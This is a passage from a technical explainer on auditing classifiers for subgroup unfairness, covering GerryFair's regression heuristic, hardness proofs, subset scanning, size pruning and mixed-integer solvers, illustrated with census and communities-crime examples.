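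Every group also has a boundary that passes through the average community. The audit could check communities with an above-average percentage of black residents, but it could not isolate majority-black communities unless the average happened to be 50%. That would require a cut-off that isn't fixed at the average. The paper's phrase "majority black communities" is therefore an imprecise description of the groups it tested.

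### Results on the training data

The researchers measured unfairness on the same 1,994 communities they used for training, and treated them as the whole population. This was reasonable for testing whether the training method worked, but someone planning to use the classifier on other communities, or in a later year, would need to audit it on new data.

The final score would probably not stay as low on new data, even if the classifier were perfectly fair. Suppose a fair classifier again wrongly flags 140 of 1,396 low-crime communities, and a group contains half of the 1,396. The group should have 70 false positives, but chance would typically shift that number by about six, which changes the score by 0.003. The worst of many groups would usually be further off. A new sample of this size therefore could not confirm that the classifier meets a limit of 0.0028. The score of 0.028 in round 1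 is more than nine times the typical chance variation for one such group, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

Each record is a community, so the audit counts a small town as much as a large city. A group containing 10% of the communities may contain much more or less than 10% of the people.

### Two attributes as a test of the heuristic

The flat surface is good evidence that the heuristic auditor worked on these two attributes. The method corrected only groups that the heuristic found, and the brute-force audit was used only to monitor the training. If the heuristic had kept missing a badly treated group, the surface would probably still have had a peak at that group after 1,300 rounds.

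A more direct test would compare, in each round, the worst score the heuristic found with the worst score on the full list. Kearns and colleagues do not report that comparison, but two of their other figures offer some evidence. For the unconstrained classifier, the brute-force audit found a group scoring 0.028 using two attributes, while the heuristic reported 0.026 using all 18. A search over all 18 includes every group defined by those two, because the other 16 weights can be set to zero. If both figures describe the same classifier, the heuristic missed a worse group that it could have found. But the difference is small, and the two experiments may have started from slightly different classifiers.

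The heuristic's success with two attributes is weak evidence that it works with 18. Every possible group in the two-attribute case comes from rotating one line around a point, so a search that gets the direction roughly right finds a group close to the worst one. With 18 attributes, the search has to get the proportions between 18 weights roughly right, and a regression can return a group that is far from the worst.

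The brute-force audit also did not check the other 16 attributes. The classifier of round 1,301 could still make many more mistakes on communities with a large Hispanic population, or on mostly black communities with low incomes, and the surface would not show it. Running the exact method on all 153 pairs would reveal a large enough gap for the Hispanic communities, and would also test the heuristic 153 times instead of once. Both auditors could still miss groups defined by three or more attributes.

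## Why no fast method is guaranteed to find the worst group

The heuristic auditor in the communities experiment was not guaranteed to find the worst group. Kearns and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast auditor can be guaranteed to do so on every dataset. A fast auditor is one that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of attributes and cases. The proof shows that finding an unfair group is essentially the same problem as weak agnostic learning, which earlier researchers had shown to be hard.

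### An unfair group is a prediction rule

Suppose someone tries to guess a lender's decisions from the applicants' protected attributes alone. If the lender treats one group differently, knowing who belongs to that group helps.

Suppose a lender accepts 500 of 1,000 applicants, but only 60 of the 200 in one group. The guesser predicts "rejected" for everyone in the group and "accepted" for everyone else. This is right for 140 people in the group and 440 outside it, or 58% of all applicants, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The group's gamma-unfairness is 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, and the advantage over chance is 0.08, twice as much. This is because the group has 40 fewer acceptances than the overall rate implies and everyone else has 40 more, and each difference adds 40 correct predictions.

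The relation is exact whenever the overall rate (the base rate) is 50%:

accuracy = 1/2 + 2 × gamma-unfairness

At other acceptance rates, 50% is the wrong comparison. If a lender accepts 10% of applicants, guessing "rejected" for everyone is right 90% of the time even if no group is treated unfairly. Hsu and colleagues proved a version of the result that holds at every rate. It uses a rule that guesses "accepted" for group members and "rejected" for everyone else. The rule's accuracy differs, in either direction, by twice the group's score from what it would be if decisions were unrelated to membership. If 30% of applicants are accepted and 20% belong to the group, the rule would be right 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 62% of the time by chance, so a rule that is right 66% of the time identifies a group with a score of 0.02.

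### From learning to auditing and back

A learning problem has cases with attributes and yes-or-no labels, and a class of rules for predicting the labels. In weak agnostic learning, if some rule in the class beats chance by a given margin, the learner must, with high probability, return a rule that beats chance by a possibly smaller margin. It is called "agnostic" because no rule in the class has to fit the labels perfectly, and "weak" because a small advantage over chance is enough.

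If a fast learner exists, an auditor can train it to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes. In the proof by Kearns and colleagues, if some group scores 0.04, then some rule predicts those decisions with at least 54% accuracy. A learner that falls one percentage point short of that returns a rule with at least 53% accuracy. That rule defines a group scoring at least 0.015, which is half of the rule's three-point advantage over 50%.

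The proof loses a factor of two because its first step uses a loose bound. The exact relation implies that the best rule is right at least 58% of the time, so a learner that comes within one percentage point of that accuracy returns a rule that is right at least 57% of the time and has a score of at least 0.035.

The opposite direction proves hardness. Suppose someone has a fast auditor and a learning problem in which half the labels are "yes". They can give the auditor the labels as a lender's decisions and the attributes as protected attributes. If some rule is right 58% of the time, it defines a group scoring 0.04. An auditor that falls at most 0.01 short of the best score then returns a group scoring at least 0.03. The published proof guarantees that this group yields a rule with at least 53% accuracy, and the exact relation between score and accuracy gives at least 56%. A fast auditor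 would therefore provide a fast way to learn, so fast auditing is impossible if fast learning is.

Both directions assume that the class contains the complement of every group. Linear threshold subgroups meet this condition, but conjunctions don't, because "everyone except black women" is not a conjunction. An auditor with a learner for conjunctions can make up for the missing complements by running it a second time with the decisions reversed. The same argument applies to false positive rates when it is restricted to the truly negative cases, with a false positive rate of 50%.

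### What this rules out for conjunctions and thresholds

*Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) gives the strongest results on learning conjunctions. Even when some conjunction predicts 99% of the labels correctly, finding one that predicts 51% correctly is NP-hard. The same is true if 99% is replaced by any figure below 100%, and 51% by any figure above 50%. A fast method for one NP-hard problem would yield fast methods for a vast range of other problems, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists (the assumption that P ≠ NP).

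Half the labels in these hard cases are positive, so we can convert the accuracies into scores with the exact relation. An accuracy of 99% corresponds to a score of 0.245, just below the maximum of 0.25 at a 50% base rate, and an accuracy of 51% to a score of 0.005. Unless P = NP, no fast auditor is guaranteed to find a conjunction scoring even 0.005 in data where another scores 0.245. Earlier theorems left more room for approximate methods. One, according to Feldman and colleagues, ruled out only accuracies within a factor of 767/770 of the best.

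The theorem also covers methods that return a linear threshold instead of a conjunction. Every conjunction is a linear threshold subgroup, so auditing thresholds is at least as hard as auditing conjunctions. Ghoshal and Saket (2019), in *Hardness of Learning DNFs using Halfspaces*, extended the result to any rule that combines a fixed number of thresholds. Kearns and colleagues also list groups with curved boundaries, defined by polynomials of limited degree, as hard to audit.

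An audit of single attributes can miss such a large gap. Suppose a lender accepts 500 people and rejects 500, and the data record ten health conditions. Every accepted person has exactly one condition, with 50 people for each. Among the rejected, 450 people have no condition and 50 have all ten. Each condition therefore affects 50 accepted and 50 rejected people, so the audit finds a 50% acceptance rate both among people with that condition and among people without it. But the lender rejects all 450 people who have none of the ten conditions, and that group scores 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.225.

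An audit of pairs would expose this pattern, because the lender rejects everyone with two or more conditions. The building block in the proof by Feldman and colleagues is harder to detect, because every combination of up to four attributes is equally common among positive and negative cases. An audit capped at four attributes per group would therefore find no gap. The full proof joins many such blocks so that finding the right attributes among a large number requires solving an NP-hard labeling problem.

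These theorems apply only to learners that must return a particular kind of rule. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2025) point out in *Faster Algorithms for Agnostically Learning Disjunctions and their Implications* that a fast learner might still exist if it could return another kind. An auditor could use such a learner to rule out unfair conjunctions, because if it could not beat chance, no conjunction could do so by a meaningful margin. But if it did beat chance, its rule might not describe any group in the class.

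The fastest known method of this kind, from the same paper, takes time roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of the number of attributes, where the previous best used the square root. For 1,000 attributes, this reduces the exponent from about 32 to 10, ignoring smaller factors. The method handles people with few of the recorded attributes by approximating the rule with a polynomial. For people with more attributes, it guesses a person to whom an "any of these attributes" rule does not apply. If the guess is right, none of that person's attributes can be in the rule, so the method discards them and repeats. This is much faster than listing every conjunction, but the running time still grows faster than any polynomial in the number of attributes.

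### Hiding an unfair group in Gaussian data

These proofs use artificial data, so researchers have asked whether auditing is easier when the data follow a simple distribution. The usual test case is Gaussian data, in which the attributes are independent and each follows a bell curve centered on zero. Some fast learners for Gaussian data guarantee an error within a fixed multiple of the best rule's, but this doesn't help an auditor, because if the best rule is wrong 42% of the time, a guarantee of at most twice that error allows 84%.

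Hsu and colleagues used their exact relation to get around this. Among groups of the same size, the chance figure is constant, so the group with the largest gap corresponds to either the most or the least accurate rule. An auditor can therefore run a learner twice for each of a range of group sizes, once with the decisions reversed. The learner has to find a rule whose accuracy is within a fixed number of percentage points of the best rule's.

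Such a learner exists for linear thresholds through the origin, those with a cut-off of zero. On Gaussian data these groups all contain half the population, so the auditor needs to check only one size. For any error ε, the method finds, with high probability, a group whose score is within ε of the worst. Its running time is polynomial in the number of attributes, but the exponent increases as ε gets smaller. Computer scientists call a method like this a polynomial-time approximation scheme.

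The scheme is mainly of theoretical interest. It uses averages of products of attributes, and the number of factors in each product grows in proportion to 1/ε⁴. With ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the products have up to 10,000 factors. Eighteen attributes have about 10^56 such products, far more than the 6.5 × 10^41 threshold groups on the complete list for the communities data. Auditors can test whether their data are close enough to Gaussian for the scheme without adding much running time, but yes-or-no attributes such as sex would fail the test.

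For thresholds with a free cut-off, Hsu and colleagues proved a hardness result that holds even on Gaussian data, assuming that a problem called Learning With Errors is hard. In this problem, someone uses secret weights to compute weighted sums of many random lists of numbers, adds a little noise to each sum, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. The task is to tell these remainders from random numbers. Some encryption schemes depend on this being hard. The theorem assumes it is hard even for methods whose running time grows somewhat more slowly than exponentially.

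In their proof, Hsu and colleagues turn this problem into a lending decision. The secret weights give every applicant a position on a line. The classifier divides the line into narrow bands and accepts applicants in every other band, with a little noise. The decisions look random to anyone who does not know the weights.

An auditor who knows the weights can easily find an unfair group. The auditor picks a thin slice in the middle of an accepting band and forms two groups, one of everyone above the bottom of the slice and one of everyone below its top. Together the groups count every applicant once and the people in the slice twice. If both groups had a 50% acceptance rate, the slice would too, but the classifier accepts nearly everyone in it, so at least one group must have a gap. If the slice contains 2% of applicants, one of the groups scores at least about 0.005.

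A fast auditor that detected this gap would also solve Learning With Errors, so the theorem applies even to an auditor that only has to determine whether an unfair group exists. A fast auditor also cannot guarantee finding a group with even a tenth or a thousandth of the worst score. Hsu and colleagues show that this holds even if the guaranteed fraction is allowed to shrink as one over a fixed power of the number of attributes.

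Neither boundary of the slice passes through the origin, so the proof did not settle whether thresholds through the origin were easier. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) showed that they are hard too, under the same kind of assumption. The paper considers the group of everyone with a positive position. The bell curve has fewer people further from the center, so each accepting band on the positive side contains slightly more people than the rejecting band beyond it, while on the negative side each rejecting band contains slightly more than the accepting band beyond it. If each band is a tenth of a standard deviation wide and the noise is negligible, the classifier accepts about 52% of people on the positive side and 48% on the negative side, so the group scores about 0.01.

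### A fixed error and a shrinking error

The 2024 approximation scheme and the 2026 hardness theorem both concern thresholds through the origin on Gaussian data. They are compatible because the scheme works with a fixed error, while the theorem concerns an error that shrinks as the number of attributes grows.

In the proof by Huang and Juba, adding attributes makes the bands narrower, which lowers the hidden group's score. Suppose an auditor runs the scheme with an error of 0.01. With enough attributes, the hidden group scores less than 0.01, and the scheme can return any group without breaking its guarantee. The auditor can reduce the error, but this raises the exponent in the running time. If the error keeps shrinking as attributes are added, the exponent keeps growing, and the running time is no longer polynomial.

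The same thing happens with conjunctions of independent attributes that each split the population in half. A cap of six attributes per group is enough for a limit of 0.01. With a limit of 1/d for d attributes, the cap has to rise with d, from 10 for 1,024 attributes to 20 for about a million, so no fixed power of d bounds the number of groups.

The table shows what is known about Gaussian data, where d is the number of attributes and c is any positive constant, however small.

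| Allowed error in the score | Thresholds through the origin | Thresholds with a free cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Any fixed value, such as 0.01 | Polynomial time (Hsu and colleagues) | No scheme known to Hsu and colleagues |
| Shrinking more slowly than 1/√(log d) | Not settled by these results | Not settled by these results |
| 1/(log d)^(1/2 + c) | No polynomial-time method if Learning With Errors is hard (Huang and Juba) | No polynomial-time method if Learning With Errors is hard (Hsu and colleagues) |

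The theorems describe how running time grows, so an auditor can't use them to predict how long a particular audit will take. The logarithm also grows so slowly that, ignoring constants, 1/√(log d) is 0.59 for 18 attributes and still 0.27 for a million. Both values exceed 0.25, the upper limit on a group's score at a 50% base rate.

Hsu and colleagues leave open whether a better guarantee is possible for conjunctions on Gaussian or similar data. They consider conjunctions more natural for auditing, and suggest that conjunctions might be easier to audit because they can express a smaller range of groups.

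### Why keeping the number of attributes fixed helps

All these hardness results apply when the number of attributes can grow without limit. If the number is fixed, an auditor can list every group in polynomial time, which is the formal reason restricting the attributes works.

For conjunctions of d yes-or-no attributes, there are 3^d groups regardless of the number of cases, so doubling the cases only doubles the time needed to score every group. For thresholds through the origin, Cover's formula implies that the number of groups grows roughly as the number of cases to the power d − 1. Doubling the cases therefore multiplies the number of groups by 2 for two attributes, 4 for three and about 131,000 for eighteen. The growth is polynomial for any fixed d, but d must also be small for checking every group to be practical.

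A cleverer method is unlikely to remove d from the exponent. Giannopoulos, Knauer and Rote (2009), in *The parameterized complexity of some geometric problems in unbounded dimension*, studied the problem of satisfying as many of n linear inequalities in d variables as possible. All the exact methods they knew of take time of about n to a power proportional to d, and they describe these methods as basically brute force. Finding the best-fitting threshold is an instance of this problem. The variables are the weights, and each case contributes one inequality: its weighted sum must be positive if the label is "yes" and negative if it is "no".

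Any method whose exponent grows more slowly than d would provably violate the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time in the worst case. The limit also applies to audits, because at a 50% base rate the best-fitting threshold also defines the worst group. Anyone can balance the labels to reach 50% without changing the problem, because reversing the signs of a case's attributes together with its label leaves its inequality unchanged.

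Limiting each conjunction to a fixed number of attributes also keeps the number of conjunctions polynomial, so the unfair conjunctions in the NP-hardness proofs must combine more and more attributes as the data grow.

### Worst cases and real data

A hardness theorem shows that some datasets are too hard for any fast method, but an auditor's data may not be among them. An ordinary lending model is unlikely to accept people in alternate narrow bands along a secret direction. A developer could in principle build such a model on purpose, but the unfair group would depend on arbitrary weights for many attributes, so it would seldom match the people a prejudiced lender wanted to exclude.

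Kearns and colleagues emphasize that the equivalence between auditing and learning holds for each dataset separately, so a learning method that works well on a dataset can also audit it. Common methods such as logistic regression often find good rules in problems that are hard in theory. An auditor can therefore train a model to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes, then measure the unfairness of the group the model picks out. This search can miss an unfair group. The theorems allow a method that is always fast if it sometimes makes such mistakes, and they also allow one that is always right but sometimes slow.

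## Searching many attributes without listing every group

Several methods search a large group class without scoring every group in it. Some are fast but can miss the worst group, while others can prove they have found it but sometimes run out of time. Most use the fact that a group's score is a sum over its members. In a false positive audit, each truly negative member whom the classifier flagged adds one minus the overall false positive rate, and each one it did not flag subtracts the overall rate. Dividing the total by the number of cases gives the group's gamma-unfairness, with a plus sign if the group's false positive rate is above the overall rate and a minus sign if it is below.

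### The regression in GerryFair

GerryFair, the program that Kearns and colleagues released, treats these amounts as costs. To look for a group with a high false positive rate, its auditor reverses their signs. Among truly negative cases, adding a flagged person to the group then has a negative cost, and adding an unflagged person has a positive one. Truly positive cases have zero cost. The worst group is the one with the lowest total cost.

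Finding that group exactly is the hard problem, so the auditor instead fits a linear regression that predicts each case's cost from the protected attributes, and selects everyone whose predicted cost is below zero. Because the prediction is a weighted sum of attributes, the selected group is a linear threshold subgroup.

Suppose a court's tool has scored 100 defendants. Of these, 32 are truly negative, with eight in each of the four combinations of race and age. The tool wrongly flagged 16 of the 32, a false positive rate of 50%, so each flagged person has a cost of −0.5 and each unflagged person has a cost of 0.5.

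| | Truly negative | Wrongly flagged | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, under 25 | 8 | 7 | −0.375 |
| White, under 25 | 8 | 5 | −0.125 |
| Black, 25 or over | 8 | 3 | 0.125 |
| White, 25 or over | 8 | 1 | 0.375 |

The regression gives this rule, where each attribute counts as 1 if it applies and 0 if not:

predicted cost = 0.375 − 0.5 × (under 25) − 0.25 × (black)

The predicted cost is negative for everyone under 25, so the auditor returns that group. The tool wrongly flagged 12 of the group's 16 truly negative members, or 75%. Those 16 are 16% of all defendants, so the score is 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04, and no threshold on race and age gives a higher one. The auditor then reverses the costs to search for a group with a low rate, and finds the defendants aged 25 or over, with the same score.

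With 18 attributes and about 1,400 truly negative communities, the regression needs roughly 450,000 multiplications, which a computer does in a small fraction of a second. The score of the group the regression returns is only a lower bound on the true unfairness.

The shortcut can fail completely because the regression is fitted to predict every case's cost rather than to find the lowest-cost group. In the earlier race-and-sex example, the rule accepts only black men and white women, and half of each combination is unqualified. The average cost is zero for each race and each sex, so the regression gives both attributes zero weight and predicts zero cost for everyone. The auditor finds nothing, although black men alone are a threshold subgroup with a score of 0.0625. GerryFair's regression therefore misses the pattern that Kearns and colleagues used to introduce the problem. The four combinations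 would seldom balance exactly in real data, but even when they didn't, the regression would usually return a whole race or a whole sex, with a score close to zero.

An auditor can fix this by adding a column that multiplies race by sex. Eighteen attributes produce 153 products of two attributes and 816 of three, which a regression can handle if there are enough cases. Kearns and colleagues also suggest other learning methods, such as boosting and neural networks, and some of these can detect combinations without extra columns.

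The amount of computation becomes a problem when there are many models to audit. In *Genetic programming approaches to learning fair classifiers*, La Cava and Moore (2020) evolved populations of 100 models over 100 generations. They considered GerryFair's auditor to need too much computation to run on every model in every generation, so they used it only to judge the final models' predictions on new data. By that measure, their methods achieved better combinations of fairness and precision than GerryFair's training method on all four datasets. Randomly generated models did about as well as the best of their methods. They suggest checking how stable the auditor's estimates are, since the worst group may differ between training and test data. The comparison also covers only the unfairness that a linear regression can find.

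### Scanning one attribute at a time

Subset scanning is a different kind of fast search that starts from some group and improves it one attribute at a time. Suppose the current group is women under 40 and the auditor is looking for groups with a high acceptance rate. The scan keeps sex and age fixed and chooses which races to include. Nine recorded races form 511 possible sets, but the scan does not have to try them all because the score is a sum. The scan computes the acceptance rate of women under 40 in each race and keeps the races whose rate is above the overall rate. It then does the same for the next attribute, and stops when a full pass through the attributes changes nothing.

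The result depends on where the scan starts. In the race-and-sex example, each race and each sex has an acceptance rate of exactly 50%, so a scan that starts from the whole population finds no single change that helps. A scan that starts from black people finds that men raise the score and women lower it, so it returns black men. Running the scan from many random groups makes it less likely to miss the worst group, but does not guarantee finding it.

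One pass over 14 attributes for the 13,837 people in the Hawaii and Maine data takes about 194,000 checks. A search with a thousand starts and ten passes per start would take about 1.9 billion checks, or about 20 seconds at 100 million checks a second.

*Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2016) presents a scan of this type that looks for groups for which a model's predicted risks are wrong. It uses a likelihood-based score instead of gamma-unfairness. Kearns and colleagues object that Zhang and Neill try to audit all possible subgroups, which creates a severe multiple-testing problem and risks overfitting. How serious this is depends on how many values the attributes have. With 10 age bands, 6 regions of birth, 2 sexes and 9 races, allowing any set of values for each attribute gives about 99 million groups instead of 2,310. The margin of error for weighted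 scores grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups, so it becomes only about 40% wider. The objection is stronger when attributes have hundreds of values, because the scan can then build a group from values that had bad results by chance. Testing the group on separate data guards against this.

### Pruning by group size

An exact search can also skip most of the groups. Adding a condition never makes a group larger, so if there are too few black women over 60, there are also too few black women over 60 with a disability. The search starts with single attributes and adds one condition at a time. When a group falls below a minimum size, the search drops it and every narrower group within it. DivExplorer and SliceLine, two tools from 2021 that look for the groups where a model does worst, both prune by size.

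For gamma-unfairness, an auditor can derive the minimum group size from the limit, though in many applications it is a matter of judgment. If the overall acceptance rate is 50%, no group's gap can exceed 50 points. With a limit of 0.01, a group with less than 2% of the population always passes, so the auditor can drop it without missing a violation.

The search can often stop even earlier by counting acceptances and rejections. Suppose a group of 33 people, out of 1,000 applicants, contains 15 who were accepted and 18 who were rejected. The highest-scoring subgroup with a high acceptance rate would contain only the 15 accepted applicants and score 15 × 0.5 / 1,000 = 0.0075. The highest-scoring subgroup with a low rate would contain only the 18 rejected applicants and score 0.009. No subgroup can exceed 0.01, so the search drops the group, although it makes up 3.3% of the population.

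If 18 independent attributes each split the population in half, a search with a 2% minimum group size would examine the same 1.5 million groups as a search capped at six attributes per group, and would skip the other 386 million. On 1,994 cases, that takes about 3 billion checks, or half a minute.

Rare attributes make pruning much less effective. If the data record 40 medical conditions, each affecting 1% of people independently, there are about 1.1 trillion groups defined by the absence of some of them. The smallest still contains 67% of the population, so pruning by size eliminates none of them. An auditor can cap the number of conditions per group, or check only for the presence of a rare condition, but the audit then covers fewer groups.

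### Turning the audit into an optimization problem

In mixed-integer optimization, a general-purpose program called a solver searches over yes-or-no choices and can prove that its answer is the best possible. In 2025, Němeček and colleagues used this method to find the conjunction whose share of people differs most between two sets of people. This largest difference is called the maximum subgroup discrepancy.

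The solver makes one yes-or-no choice for each value of each attribute, such as "female" or "aged in the seventh band". A choice of 1 means that the conjunction requires that value. Their 14-attribute datasets have 65 such values. A membership variable for each person then records whether that person belongs to the group, and two kinds of constraint tie it to the choices:

- membership ≤ 1 − choice, for each value the person lacks
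- membership ≥ 1 − (number of chosen values the person lacks)

If the conjunction requires "female", the first constraint sets every man's membership to 0. The second sets a person's membership to 1 if they have all the chosen values. Once the solver has chosen the values, these constraints force each membership to be 0 or 1, so the solver doesn't have to decide each person's membership separately. One more yes-or-no variable indicates which of the two sets the group is more common in, and the solver maximizes the difference between the group's shares of the two sets.

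The group must also have at least ten members. This constraint has little effect on the worst score in a large sample. Even in a sample of 1,000 split evenly between the two sets, ten people make up at most 2% of either set.

Solvers avoid listing every group by calculating upper bounds on the gap that whole sets of groups could have. Suppose the largest gap found so far is for a group whose share of accepted applicants is 12 percentage points higher than its share of rejected applicants, and disabled people are 8% of the accepted. No group of disabled people can have a gap above 8 points in that direction, so the solver can discard every conjunction that requires a disability, which removes about 2 billion of 5.9 billion conjunctions.

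Němeček and colleagues ran the method on ten datasets of US census records, with four to 14 attributes. They used five sample sizes and five random seeds per dataset, for a total of 250 runs, each limited to ten minutes. The solver proved that it had found the worst group in 237 runs, including some on data with more than 5 billion conjunctions. The other 13 runs were on three datasets that combined many attributes with many people. The researchers also tried two general rule-learning programs, Ripper and BRCG-light, which look for good rules without proving them best. The solver always found the largest difference of the three.

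These results may be better than an auditor should expect for a nearly fair classifier. All the 14-attribute datasets compare the populations of two states, such as Hawaii and Maine, where large differences are easy to find. The worst group's shares differed by about 0.7 in one comparison and 0.3 in another. Finding a large difference early lets the solver discard many branches. If the best difference so far were only 0.02, the solver could not discard the disabled applicants in the example above, so proving that a classifier is fair may take longer than finding that one is unfair.

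A solver that reaches its time limit still reports the best group it has found and an upper bound on the score of any group it has not ruled out. If these are 0.030 and 0.034, the worst score is between them. Neither the regression nor the scan gives an upper bound. Němeček and colleagues cite an estimate that better software alone makes solvers about 22% faster each year, which would make them about seven times faster in a decade.

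### Why both measures pick the same worst group

The 2025 method finds the group that maximizes a difference between shares, whereas an audit for statistical parity needs the group with the highest gamma-unfairness. Němeček and colleagues proved in a 2026 paper that these are always the same group.

A count of people shows why. Suppose there are n applicants and the acceptance rate is b. If a group has k fewer acceptances than the overall rate implies, it also has k more rejections. Its share of the accepted is therefore k / (bn) below its share of the population, and its share of the rejected is k / ((1 − b)n) above it. Adding the two distances gives the relation already used to estimate sample sizes:

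difference between the shares = (k / n) / (b(1 − b))

Here k / n is the group's gamma-unfairness. The divisor b(1 − b) is the same for every group, so both measures rank groups in the same order. Suppose a lender accepts 500 of 1,000 applicants, and black women are 50 of the accepted and 80 of the rejected. At the overall acceptance rate of 50%, 65 of these 130 women would be accepted, so they are 15 short and their gamma-unfairness is 15 / 1,000 = 0.015. They make up 16% of the rejected and 10% of the accepted, a difference of 0.06, which equals 0.015 / 0.25.

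An auditor who uses the difference still has to convert the limit. A gamma-unfairness limit of 0.01 corresponds to a difference of 0.04 if the classifier accepts half the applicants, and of 0.11 if it accepts 10%.

### The solver against GerryFair

In the 2026 paper, the researchers compared the solver with GerryFair on five census prediction tasks, using samples of 50,000 Californians. They treated the true outcomes as the decisions, so they measured unfairness in the data itself. They gave the solver 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours.

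For conjunctions, the solver proved that it had found the worst group, and both measures led to the same one, as the theorem predicts. For linear threshold subgroups, the class that GerryFair searches, the solver consistently found groups that were notably more unfair than GerryFair's, but it could not prove that they were the worst. The two measures led to different groups because the solver ran out of time. Thresholds are harder because each person's membership becomes a separate yes-or-no choice. For the income data, the solver makes up to 50,000 yes-or-no choices for thresholds but only 27 for conjunctions.

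The solver began its threshold search from GerryFair's own group, or from a logistic regression where GerryFair's group caused numerical problems. When it started from GerryFair's group, it could only match or improve on it, so the two methods were not compared on equal terms. The experiment does show that GerryFair's results could be improved. Němeček and colleagues conclude that GerryFair might declare a classifier fair when someone could show that it is not.

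They also measured how much time the solver needs. It sometimes failed to find the worst conjunction in five minutes, but in ten it found the same conjunctions as in the full run. With the ten-minute limit, it was also faster than GerryFair on the income data, which has four attributes. The solver can merge people with identical attributes, which helps here because the 195,665 people in the full income dataset have at most 1,080 different combinations of age band, region of birth, sex and race.

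In threshold searches on the full datasets, the solver typically came within 2% of its final score in a few minutes, and by ten minutes the median run was indistinguishable from its final result. The solver was slowest on the employment task, which covers 378,817 people, and took about 1.3 hours to overtake GerryFair. In a one-off audit, it is worth spending an hour or so to find a worse group that the fast method missed.

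Conjunctions are also easier to understand than threshold rules. In the data on travel times, the worst conjunction was white women, while the threshold rule had 18 weights and defined a group that is hard to describe in words. An auditor could use the threshold search to measure how much unfairness exists and the conjunction search to explain where it is.

### Training with only a few groups enforced

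Němeček and colleagues also used the search to train fair classifiers. Writing a constraint for each of 56 million groups would be impractical, so they added constraints only as needed. The solver produces a classifier, and a second search looks for a group that exceeds the limit. If the search finds one, the method adds a constraint for that group and runs the solver again.

They trained linear classifiers on 10,000 people per task, with a four-hour limit and five minutes for each search. The limit on false positive unfairness was 0.01, or 0.005 for the mobility task, where even an unconstrained classifier met 0.01. No run enforced the unfairness limit on more than 47 groups. The table gives the averages.

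| Census task | Attributes | Conjunctions in the class | Conjunctions enforced | Thresholds enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 1,229 | 3.8 | 11.3 |
| Travel time | 6 | 47,339 | 5.0 | 10.7 |
| Mobility | 11 | 11,567,699 | 0.8 | 21.3 |
| Employment | 11 | 18,381,599 | 22.5 | 15.9 |
| Public health coverage | 12 | 56,008,799 | 9.9 | 13.9 |

A few constraints are enough because groups overlap. Reducing the errors for black people, for example, also changes the scores of black women, black people over 60 and many other groups. But nobody knows in advance which groups will matter, so the search still has to cover the whole class of groups.

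The classifiers lost only a little accuracy and kept to the limit on the training data. On new data they often exceeded it slightly, mostly by less than half. Some excess is normal, because chance inflates the worst score among many groups. Classifiers trained with threshold groups usually met the limit on new data as well, but their guarantee is weaker, because failing to find an unfair group in a five-minute search does not prove that none exists. On the public health coverage task, GerryFair's classifiers were less accurate and exceeded the limit even on the training data.

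### When a solver reports that no unfair group exists

When a solver finds no unfair group, the auditor takes this as evidence that the classifier is fair. Hsu and colleagues object to relying on solvers for this kind of proof. They argue that commercial solvers are fast partly because they are not fully sound, because of rounding errors and the complicated shortcuts they use to discard branches. They write that making a solver that is both fast and always right when it reports "no solution" is still a research challenge.

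The objection applies only when the solver finds no group. If it returns one, anyone can recompute the group's score, so an error in the solver does not matter. Davidson and Ravi's program looks for the smallest combination of attributes that is rare in one class and common in the others, such as one shared by at most 10% of the people flagged as outliers and at least 20% of everyone else. Using it on face images, they found that an outlier detector trained to be fair to each attribute treated 48% of pairs of attributes unfairly, compared with 39% for the ordinary version. For combinations of three, the figures were 64% and 49%. An auditor can check each of these findings by counting. But Davidson and Ravi also deem a system fair if the solver finds no such combination, and that conclusion depends on the solver being correct.

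Neither paper by Němeček and colleagues answers the objection. Rounding can matter in their threshold search because solvers accept tiny violations of a constraint. A person whose weighted sum is almost exactly at the cut-off can therefore end up on either side. The formulation separates the two sides by a margin of one millionth, but solvers usually tolerate errors of about that size. Rounding is less of a risk for conjunctions, because their membership constraints contain only zeros and ones.

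An auditor can check a solver's "fair" result in several ways. The solver's upper bound should be clearly below the limit, since a bound of 0.0099 against a limit of 0.01 leaves little room for error. The auditor can also run a second solver that uses different shortcuts, which is unlikely to make the same mistake. For conjunctions, a pruned search can confirm the result using only whole-number counts, if pruning keeps the list short enough.

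### Testing a search that has no guarantee

The most direct test of a heuristic auditor is to plant an unfair group and see whether the auditor finds it. In the communities data, about 1,396 of the 1,994 communities are truly low-crime. Suppose again that the classifier wrongly flags 140 of them. The tester first shuffles the 140 flags at random among the low-crime communities, so that any remaining connection with the protected attributes is due to chance. The tester then picks a group and moves 40 flags from communities outside it to communities inside it. The overall rate stays the same, and the group's surplus rises by 40 false positives, or 0.02. The auditor passes if it returns any group that scores at least as high as the planted one, since an overlapping group may be just as bad.

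One success proves little, so the tester repeats the test with different planted groups. If the auditor passes all 59 of 59 tests, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of groups of that kind, but the result does not extend to other kinds. The regression in GerryFair would probably do well if each planted group were defined by a single attribute, and would fail if the planted unfairness canceled out on every attribute. The tests should therefore include conjunctions of two and three attributes, thresholds with random weights, and opposite gaps for black men and black women.

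Any search that picks the worst of many groups will find some unfairness by chance. Running the auditor on a few hundred shuffles of the flags, with nothing planted, shows how much. If the highest score exceeds 0.012 in 5% of the shuffles, a score of 0.010 in the real audit is weak evidence of a problem.

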